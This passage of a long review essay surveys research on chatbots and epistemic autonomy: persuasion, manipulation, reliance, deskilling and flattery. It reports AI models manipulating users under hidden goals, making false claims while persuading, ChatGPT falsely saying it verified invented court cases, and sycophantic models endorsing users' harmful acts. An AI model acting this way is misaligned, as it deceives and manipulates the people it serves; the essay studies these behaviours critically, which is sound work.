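Both sides of the boiling frog debate can use this result. About six-sevenths of the change had disappeared, so a single conversation has little lasting effect. But opinions don't seem to fade at the steady rate that the simple model of accumulation assumed. In the 2025 study, about 60% of the effect disappeared in the first month, and at that rate almost nothing would have been left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, and the true remainder could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Still, it suggests that most of a persuasive effect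 fades quickly while a small part lasts. If those small parts add up over many conversations, the accumulation premise could be true.

People can also act on a chatbot's advice without changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to try to persuade 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of a few minutes made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign with their name and email address. Across versions of the chatbot, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing. The chatbot mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but most signatures came from existing supporters.

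A survey of Ines's opinions could therefore miss part of what a chatbot does to her. If it prompts her to apply for a job she already half wanted, it changes her life without changing her views. Even a brief effect may have lasting results. In the contest with the canvassers, the AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. When the same people received another bonus four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect on what they gave, but they had already made the first donations.

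### Facts, falsehoods and manipulation

How persuasive chatbots are in these experiments depends mainly on how many factual claims they make. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade.

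Across the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate, but the accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on information. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model became no more convincing when the researchers told it to make things up. A model that has to produce many claims quickly apparently gets more of them wrong.

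According to Nature Asia, Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although all the models had been instructed to be truthful.

The 2026 contest also bears on epistemic autonomy, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. When unrestricted, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, and they found that the number of claims predicted how much people were persuaded. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

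This is better evidence for the small-loss premise than any shift in opinion, because it concerns how people judge, not just what they conclude. A person who responds to good evidence governs her beliefs well even if a chatbot supplies it, but these participants responded to quantity. Some caution is needed, because nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and the same people might check one that mattered to them. They may also be no better at spotting a fluent human's errors. People do notice some defects in what a chatbot tells them: *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

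Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to a Gemini model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but no such instructions. A third group, used for comparison, read cards that argued for one side, so they were also exposed to persuasion.

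In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's, yet the two models were usually about equally effective. Both outperformed the cards on most measures in policy and finance, but the cards often did as well on health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attempts to make people distrust their surroundings were associated with more. A company that counts manipulative phrases will therefore learn little about how much influence its chatbot has. Both models also manipulated people under Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence, since both concealed what they were trying to do.

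### What a personal profile adds

Schneider fears that a chatbot will use its knowledge of someone's personality to persuade them more effectively. So far, large experiments have found that knowing the user adds little. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained some versions on details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation, and no method added more than one point.

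Other studies have found larger effects from personalization. In a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT messages matched to people's personalities or political leanings were significantly more influential than generic ones. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites another experiment, in which GPT-4 with personal information had an 81.7% higher chance of increasing a person's agreement. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) makes clear that the comparison was with human debaters, so the figure combines the effect of the personal information with the AI's advantage over humans.

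There is also little research on personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly tested it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and describes an experiment in which people thought better of a system that matched their personality but were no more persuaded by it.

No experiment has given a chatbot the kind of profile Schneider describes, drawn from months of private conversation. The nearest is a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Some models had access to earlier sessions, some had a summary of a long questionnaire, and some had no information about the user. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's sense of the AI as competent, useful and close changed mainly because they kept using it, whether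 or not it had information about them. Personalisation did change how people sought advice and shared information. A profile may therefore have less effect on how persuasive any one argument is than on what users are willing to discuss, which affects how many chances the chatbot has to influence them.

If this is right, the privacy part of Schneider's argument needs some revision. Strict limits on personal data would still protect people from theft and exposure, but they would only slightly reduce a chatbot's power to persuade, because a model with no data about Ines can still give her thirty claims about rent control.

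### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can help people give up mistaken beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain it in their own words to a GPT-4 model, which answered with evidence against their version. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

It is hard to say these people lost autonomy, because they heard specific objections to their own stated reasons, which is close to what Koralus wants from an AI tutor. The result is also evidence that chatbots can do more than confirm what users already think. However, these chatbots had instructions to argue against a false belief, and an ordinary chatbot may go along with it.

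In later work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, Costello and colleagues found that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. So a chatbot's ability to change minds through evidence doesn't by itself protect people from being misled. Much depends on the instructions the model gets from its developer or whoever deploys it, which users usually can't see.

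### Writing assistants

A writing assistant suggests words as the user writes, for example by finishing her sentence. It doesn't argue with her, and she can ignore its suggestions.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Independent judges found that these participants' posts leaned the same way as the assistant. The participants' own answers to a survey after the task also leaned that way, but the survey did not measure how long the change lasted. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which reviews this research, adds that paragraph-long suggestions may influence opinions more than shorter ones.

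In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people working with an opinionated writing assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from a set the assistant had already slanted. They then rewrote the suggestions in their own tone and with their own experiences. This could explain how a view can come to feel like the writer's own, though the study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect. Ines's reading on housing had the same problem on a larger scale, because the selection of answers was unreasonable even though each answer was reasonable.

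Many writers don't notice when an assistant's suggestions are slanted. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people reviewed films using a system that favoured either praise or criticism. Those who agreed with the suggestions did not realise that the system was biased until the researchers told them. One participant who saw mostly negative suggestions had assumed that the system knew the film was bad. Writers who disagreed with the suggestions were more likely to spot the bias. If a user's views gradually shifted towards the assistant's slant, the slant could become harder to notice, but nobody has yet tested this over months.

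Warning people doesn't seem to work well. Williams-Ceci and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with other political topics and found that a warning about the assistant's bias, whether before or after the task, did not reduce the shift in attitudes. Labeling political messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive either.

People may prefer an AI's version of their opinions even when they know it is distorted. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and showed the paragraphs to 11,091 readers. With AI, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these changes, but still preferred the AI's text when they knew about them. When the researchers trained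 a system to distort less, users accepted its text less often. This is a problem for the detection premise's usual remedy, which is to help people notice the change.

### The dispute over misinformation

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already holds far more false content than anyone reads, and its spread is limited by people's attention and their demand for it, even though AI makes it cheaper to produce. AI can make fakes look better, but people who spread falsehoods could already make convincing ones, and they often just put a false caption on a real photograph. There is little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals, as AI can, makes much difference.

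The third point has held up fairly well, since personalisation had small effects in the largest experiments. The first point also has support from researchers who find large effects. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, and that it is hard to get people to have a long political conversation without paying them.

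A recent case suggests that the limit on attention still matters. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) reports that the company banned accounts behind campaigns that combined the chatbot with traditional tactics. By OpenAI's account, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough to draw official denials. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the Iranian operators' seven fake journalist identities, but the operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. Because the campaigns also relied on a front organisation and fake bylines, the case doesn't show that AI-written text can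 find an audience by itself. OpenAI can describe only the operations it caught, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch.

Critics of Simon, Altay and Mercier can answer that the three were mainly discussing posts and images, which have to compete for attention. A chatbot doesn't, because its users come to it with questions. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. If a widely used model has a slant, its answers spread that slant without a campaign, and possibly without any false statements. This reply is partly convincing, but it concerns which facts a chatbot includes rather than misinformation. It is also unclear how much an ordinary answer changes anyone's opinion, since most of the models in the large experiments were set up to persuade.

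### From one conversation to years of use

An experiment on a single conversation can show that it changed people's opinions and roughly by how much. It can also show why, as when researchers slowed the AI down and its advantage vanished. But it can overstate or understate the effect of years of use.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much chatbots change opinions, because participants are paid to attend and usually hear one side. Outside the laboratory, people also have friends, newspapers and other chatbots, some of which will argue the other side. They may also discount arguments that their chatbot keeps repeating.

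It may equally understate the effect. If each persuasive conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, ten conversations on one subject would move a person 19 points, more than any single conversation in these studies did on average. Later conversations would probably add less because they would repeat the same arguments, but they might add more if the person had come to trust the source. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. Answering it would require a study that holds the conversations weeks apart, varies their number at random, and measures opinions long after the last one.

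Even that study would measure opinions, and someone who changes their opinion for good reasons hasn't lost autonomy. A more informative study would ask people, at the start and again after a year, whether they prefer an argument with three solid points or one with thirty poor ones. If regular users of persuasive chatbots became more likely than others to prefer the thirty poor points, they would have lost some of their ability to judge evidence, whether or not their political opinions had changed.

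## Relying on chatbots for answers

A chatbot doesn't need to persuade someone who has come to it for an answer. If Ines asks how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent, she will probably believe the reply. Making a habit of this could harm her in two ways. She may lack good grounds for her beliefs, even the true ones, and over the years she may become less able to work things out for herself. Schneider argues at length that chatbot users lack good grounds but says little about the loss of ability. The evidence on that comes mostly from psychologists, education researchers and doctors.

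### True beliefs and justified beliefs

Schneider imagines having a delusion that there is a coffeehouse on Union Street. By chance, one opened there the day before. Her belief is true, but she doesn't know it, because she was right only by luck. Her belief lacks epistemic justification, and philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief.

Reliabilists think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. You know you are holding a cup because your eyesight is reliable, even if you have no idea how it works. Access internalists think a belief is justified only by reasons you are aware of or could find by reflecting. Schneider doesn't choose between these theories because she thinks beliefs taken from chatbots are unjustified under both.

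She argues that chatbots are unreliable mainly because they make things up and nobody can fully explain how they work. But a reliabilist doesn't require you to explain how your eyesight works, and so shouldn't require an explanation of how a chatbot works, as long as its answers are usually right. Not knowing how it works only makes it harder to find out whether its answers are usually right.

That leaves the error rate, which researchers can measure. Models have improved a lot since August 2024, when Schneider wrote most of her article, and even GPT-4, already over a year old then, did well on some demanding tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors without AI scored 74% on diagnosing written cases, while GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. Newer models are considerably stronger, and many look things up before answering. But in the persuasion experiments,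 a version of GPT-4o became markedly less accurate when researchers told it to concentrate on information.

A chatbot has no single level of reliability. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, points out that the share of true answers depends on the model, the topic and the wording of the question. Reliabilists face a general problem here, because one can describe the process behind any belief in many ways. Ines's process for forming her belief about rent could be described as asking a chatbot, asking a chatbot about the law, or asking a chatbot about a rule that differs between England and Scotland. These may have very different success rates, so Ines can't use a general verdict on chatbots to decide whether to believe this answer.

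For the internalist test, Schneider adopts four conditions that Steven Gubka suggested to her. The user must be able to tell, or have confidence in an expert who can tell:

- how the chatbot generated the answer;
- where its "reasons" for the answer came from;
- that nobody has tampered with the system;
- how to trace what went wrong if the answer is incorrect.

Ordinary users can't inspect the computation behind a chatbot's answer, and in early 2025 experts couldn't do much better. Researchers at Anthropic could trace only part of the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words, and they needed a few hours to understand that part. Outsiders usually can't examine a commercial model at all, and company staff may feel pressure to keep quiet about the model's defects.

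These conditions are too strict, though. No patient knows how her doctor's brain arrived at a diagnosis, and no expert could tell her. She can still ask for the doctor's reasons and check them, and chatbot users can often do the same. If the reply links to the government's page on rent increases and Ines reads that page, her belief rests on the page, and she doesn't need to know anything about language models. Schneider objects that the model she examined added its citations after writing the answer, and that they often had little to do with it. That is a good reason to open the link. So whether Ines's belief is justified in the internalist's sense depends largely on what she does after reading the reply.

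### When the model changes

Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot on 500 questions about drug doses in March, and it gets 495 right. In June the company updates the model but keeps the name. Schneider argues that the hospital can't assume the March result still holds without further study, because changing a network's parameters changes the program, and even a small change can alter how the whole system represents things. She calls the problem of applying a verdict on one version of a model to later versions the challenge of diachronic justification ("diachronic" means "across time").

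Other sources change too. Doctors forget some things and learn others, and publishers revise textbooks, but readers don't treat each new edition as an unknown. If the chatbot has scored about 99% after each of its last ten updates, the hospital has some reason to expect a similar score after the eleventh. Schneider's challenge is best read as a demand for regular retesting, since she allows that further study could settle the question.

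Unlike the hospital, which can run its test again, Ines has no test and may not know that the chatbot has been updated. An update that improves the model on average may still make it worse on the subject she cares about. Magnus adds that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, the developer may have improved the model in general or only corrected that answer.

As chatbots change, a person's earlier level of trust in them can become too high or too low. Someone who caught ChatGPT inventing a court case in 2023, and has never asked a chatbot about the law since, may now be too suspicious. The problem resembles a slow boil only if updates make answers worse, or if people's trust grows faster than chatbots' reliability.

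### Testimony and authority

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people learn by being told. Magnus gives the example of a student who tells him she is from Vermont. He believes her because he presumes that she knows where she is from and is sincere. He argues that a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can't be sincere and its output isn't ordinary testimony. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call it "quasi-testimony", but the user still has to decide whether to believe it.

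People often judge strangers online by their style, since someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. This doesn't help much with a chatbot because, as Maynard noted, it can write fluently whether or not the content is right. People also look for epistemic authorities, and a source is one if it is so much better placed than you to judge a subject that you do better to take its word than to weigh the matter yourself. Rico Hauswald has argued that an AI system can be an epistemic authority, and Moti Mizrahi has argued against this.

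Magnus also thinks a chatbot can't be an authority, because it models how people talk but has no independent contact with the things they talk about. He expects that a model trained on everything people have written about chess would play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or start telling a story about Bobby Fischer. He considers an objection from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus answers that a chatbot has also absorbed the history of the game and criticism of Shakespeare's Othello, and that any of this could disrupt its play. He also describes a 2023 case in which a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them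 in legal databases, which it had no way of searching.

A chatbot's lack of concern for the truth, which Magnus emphasizes, can't be what disqualifies it as a source. He is happy to believe an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, though the website has no concern for the truth either. The website is connected to the shop's stock records, and developers can give a chatbot similar connections. A chatbot that searches a legal database and opens the judgment has access to the source that the lawyers' version of ChatGPT lacked, although it may still misreport what it finds.

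Much of the dispute then depends on how "authority" is defined. If an authority is any source whose answers are much better than yours, GPT-4 was an authority on the written cases in the diagnosis trial. Doctors who could consult it scored only 76%, so they would have done better to defer to it more. On a stricter definition, an authority must also understand its subject and answer for its mistakes, as a hospital consultant must, and greater accuracy alone will never make a chatbot one. Ines's more urgent practical problem is working out which subjects the chatbot knows better than she does. Licences and professional bodies help patients identify competent doctors, but chatbot users have few such guides.

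### Relying on what nobody understands

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) worries about chatbots partly because they are reliable, so making them more accurate would not satisfy him. He borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from a reliable process, and reflective knowledge, which also requires understanding why the belief is well founded. Nobody has reflective knowledge of everything. Commuters can reasonably cross a bridge without knowing any structural engineering, because engineers understand it for them. Hila concludes that people have a duty to understand their own field and to monitor the sources they trust in other fields.

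If engineers start copying formulas from a chatbot because it is nearly always right, the commuters will depend on people who don't understand the bridge either. This threat grows as chatbots improve, because engineers have less reason to check. Hila's other claim, that language models only pass on what people have already worked out, is no longer true, because AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had proved. His worry about engineers doesn't depend on that claim.

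Hila admits that individual engineers may already learn their standards as rules, without knowing the reasons behind them. A profession can presumably cope with some members like this as long as enough others know the reasons, but Hila doesn't say how many would be enough, and his argument depends on that number.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) contrast search engines, which return documents for the user to judge between, with chatbots, which merge their sources into a single fluent answer. A chatbot user may feel that she knows something although she hasn't judged anything, which they call "Epistemia". If they are right, people should become more confident when they use a chatbot, even when it is wrong.

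### Accepting wrong answers

Someone who relies on a chatbot may accept a wrong answer she could have caught, fail to learn something she would otherwise have learned, or lose a skill she already had. These harms need different evidence, though news reports often treat them as one. For example, someone who accepts a wrong answer may still reason as well as she did before, so the mistake alone doesn't show that she has lost a skill.

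Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool or another person, as when someone writes a shopping list or follows a satnav. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast it with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people at the Wharton School and online, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

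Some participants had ChatGPT beside the puzzles and could use or ignore it. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it gave the wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. As Quattrociocchi and colleagues would expect, access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

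The 80% figure exaggerates how much people surrendered. People without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. Some of the people whom Shaw and Nave count as having surrendered would therefore have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It was also not foolish to trust ChatGPT with short puzzles, because participants had no reason to suspect that researchers had told it to get some of them wrong.

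People can also scrutinise answers more closely when given money and feedback for doing so. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. That is a large improvement, but they still accepted more than half. Outside a laboratory, people also seldom find out so quickly that an answer was wrong.

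*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports another such effect, which occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Knowing when to suspend judgment is part of epistemic autonomy, so this finding supports the small-loss premise more directly than a drop in puzzle scores does. The doctors in the diagnosis trial, however, trusted GPT-4 too little. Whether people defer too much seems to depend on the person and the task. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

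### Failing to learn

A student can accept only correct answers from a chatbot and still learn nothing from them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions across about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others had a version designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI.

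During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version did 127% better. On an exam they then took alone, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version showed little or no harm. The ordinary chatbot had let students get through the practice without doing most of it, but it hadn't made them lose any maths they already knew. Both versions ran on GPT-4, so the harm came from how students used the model and was avoidable.

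Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect in adults within 15 minutes. They recruited 667 people online to practise fractions. About half could use GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had been given the solutions. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems, of which the AI group solved 71% and the others 77%. An earlier run had produced a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the practice stage. Because the AI could supply the answers at that stage, more weak participants probably remained in the AI group.

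Liu and colleagues also think AI makes people give up sooner. In the earlier run, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the others skipped 11%. In the better-designed run, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants who had just lost the AI with three problems left had little reason to persist.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. The 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about fractions to begin with. The same doubt applies to a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute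 on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used a decade of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and adjust a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and didn't detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. There was no such relative fall in supervised tests, so students hadn't simply become quicker at word problems.

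College students had apparently become worse at word problems. In supervised tests, their odds of answering one correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would reduce a 60% chance to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because many students had help.

This is some of the best evidence that AI is affecting what large numbers of people know, but the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%, and the records don't show who used a chatbot. The trend also doesn't establish the accumulation premise, because most of the students tested in 2025 weren't tested in 2022. More students may have adopted chatbots each quarter without any one student getting steadily worse.

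Other studies found benefits, or harm only to some users. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers. Signs of AI use were associated with slower progress among ordinary users, but not among those linked to teams for elite international contests. Liu and colleagues cite *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin's 2026 trial at Anthropic of people learning to code, as evidence that AI weakens skills, but note its small sample. They describe most earlier evidence as correlational or limited to small samples, and name the maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues among the exceptions.

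For learning, then, the small-loss premise holds best for people who let a chatbot do their work, and may be false for those who use it as a tutor. This is limited comfort, because the same person can do both at different times. The student who began by asking ChatGPT to tidy her emails moved from the safer use to the riskier one without deciding to.

### Losing a skill

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is the study people most often cite as evidence of mental decline from chatbot use. The researchers used EEG caps, which measure electrical signals at the scalp, to record students' brain activity while they wrote essays unaided, with a search engine or with ChatGPT. According to *The Comfort Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the ChatGPT group showed the least activity in networks for memory and self-control, and copied more with each essay.

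Liu and colleagues count this study, too, among those with small samples. Low brain activity is to be expected while ChatGPT writes the essay, just as a person's legs work less hard in a lift than on the stairs. It is weak evidence that the student has become less able to write an essay, as taking the lift doesn't show that a person can no longer climb stairs.

Colonoscopy offers a better test because hospitals routinely record how often doctors find growths in the bowel, and some doctors now use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. Before their clinics introduced the system, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After the system came into routine use, they found one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. The two periods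 may have differed in other ways, such as the mix of patients, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirming.

A later study in Norway did not confirm it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

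| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no detectable change in how well either group worked alone.

The two results may be compatible. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%. In Norway, the estimate for experienced doctors was a 7% fall, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely among these doctors, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so growing experience could have hidden a slight loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The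 implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors who had trained with AI did better later, though the study included only six.

Even if the loss of skill is real, it has to be weighed against what the AI adds. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the rate at which doctors found adenomas was 40.4% without AI and 54.8% with it. A patient is therefore better off with a slightly less skilled doctor who has the AI than with a more skilled one who doesn't, as long as the system is working. This reasoning is less reassuring about Ines's ability to weigh evidence, because she needs that ability to judge whether the tool she relies on is working.

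### The comfort trap

If each use of AI replaces a little practice, skills might decline slowly for years. *The Comfort Trap* offers a simple model of this. Each day a person delegates a fraction *d* of a skill, which makes it decay, and deliberately practises a fraction *g*, which restores it. The essay's figures fit this rule, with skill measured as a share of its peak:

tomorrow's skill = today's skill − *d* × today's skill + *g* × (1 − today's skill)

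The skill stops changing when the daily loss equals the daily gain, which happens at *g* / (*g* + *d*). With delegation (*d*) at 3% and practice (*g*) at 1%, the skill settles at 25% of its peak. Doubling practice to 2% raises this only to 40%. With no practice, the skill decays towards zero.

The essay's conclusion that modest delegation leads to a large loss of skill depends on what counts as practice. Someone who delegates 3% of her writing still does 97% of it herself. If all of that counted as practice, her skill would settle at 97% of its peak. The model's figure of 25% assumes that only 1% of her writing counts as practice and that the rest of what she writes herself has no effect on her skill.

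The model also implies an implausibly fast decline. At these rates, a person at her peak would lose more than half of her skill in a month. Smaller values of *d* and *g* would slow the decline, but only their ratio determines where it ends. A person who delegated three tasks in ten thousand and practised one would also eventually fall to 25%. The essay does describe the model as deliberately simplified and expresses more confidence in the direction of the trend than in the rates.

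The person in the model can also recover her skill. If she stops delegating and keeps up her 1% of practice, in about ten weeks she regains half of what she lost, and the rest follows. The essay argues that skills are easier to lose than to regain, but the model doesn't include this. For the decline to become a trap, she would have to delegate more of her writing as she got worse at it, and so get less practice.

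*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, offers some evidence of that pattern. Once students stopped evaluating the AI's output, they turned to it even more when they got stuck, rather than repairing their own understanding. They described being ashamed of relying on it and frustrated when it was confidently wrong, and one called it a "gaslighter". The researchers think these feelings gave the students less reason to break the habit. These accounts come from a few students, so they can't show how strong the feedback is or how many people it affects.

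A reader of *The Comfort Trap* objected that its model covers people who already have a skill but leaves out children who never acquire it. The reply was that there were no comprehensive studies of children to draw on. The objection matters because an adult who gives up her chatbot may soon write as well as she used to, but a child who has never written an essay alone would have to learn from the beginning.

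## Flattery, personal advice and companionship

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no answer they could look up. Suppose Ines misses an old friend's birthday dinner because of a deadline. The friend sends a hurt message, and Ines asks her chatbot whether the friend is overreacting. The chatbot has only Ines's side of the story, and she would be pleased to hear that she was right to put her work first.

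### How approval could feed itself

Critics worry that answers like this start a loop:

1. Ines likes the answer and gives it a thumbs up.
2. The developer trains a preference model, a second program, to predict such ratings and tunes the chatbot towards answers that score well, which makes it slightly more agreeable.
3. Ines feels that the chatbot understands her. She trusts it more and brings it her next quarrel, and later her doubts about her boyfriend.
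4. On these subjects she badly wants to be in the right and can't easily check the answer, so her ratings reward agreement more than they did when she asked about cover letters.

The ratings and tuning change the chatbot for everyone who uses it, and Ines herself changes as her trust in it grows. If both happen, her losses could compound, which is consistent with the accumulation premise. But the loop stops if users dislike heavier flattery, if the developer gives other goals more weight than ratings, if Ines gets bored, or if another friend tells her that she behaved badly.

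### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models sided with the user. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was apparently 48 percentage points higher. When users described something harmful or dishonest, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed it in 47% of the cases where they took a clear side.

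The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found all of these writers at fault, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases. This result is weaker than it looks, because a model answering at random would also have cleared about half of them. To show a bias towards the user, we would need to know how often the models condemn people whom the forum cleared.

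In the most realistic of three experiments in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other as unjustified and unacceptable. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and thought its answers were better, and their rating of how likely they were to use it again was 13% higher.

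In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, read a reply and wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but it changed their judgment by the same amount. This bears on the novelty premise because it suggests that flattery from a friend works just as well, and that a chatbot's flattery would be new mainly in how often people get it.

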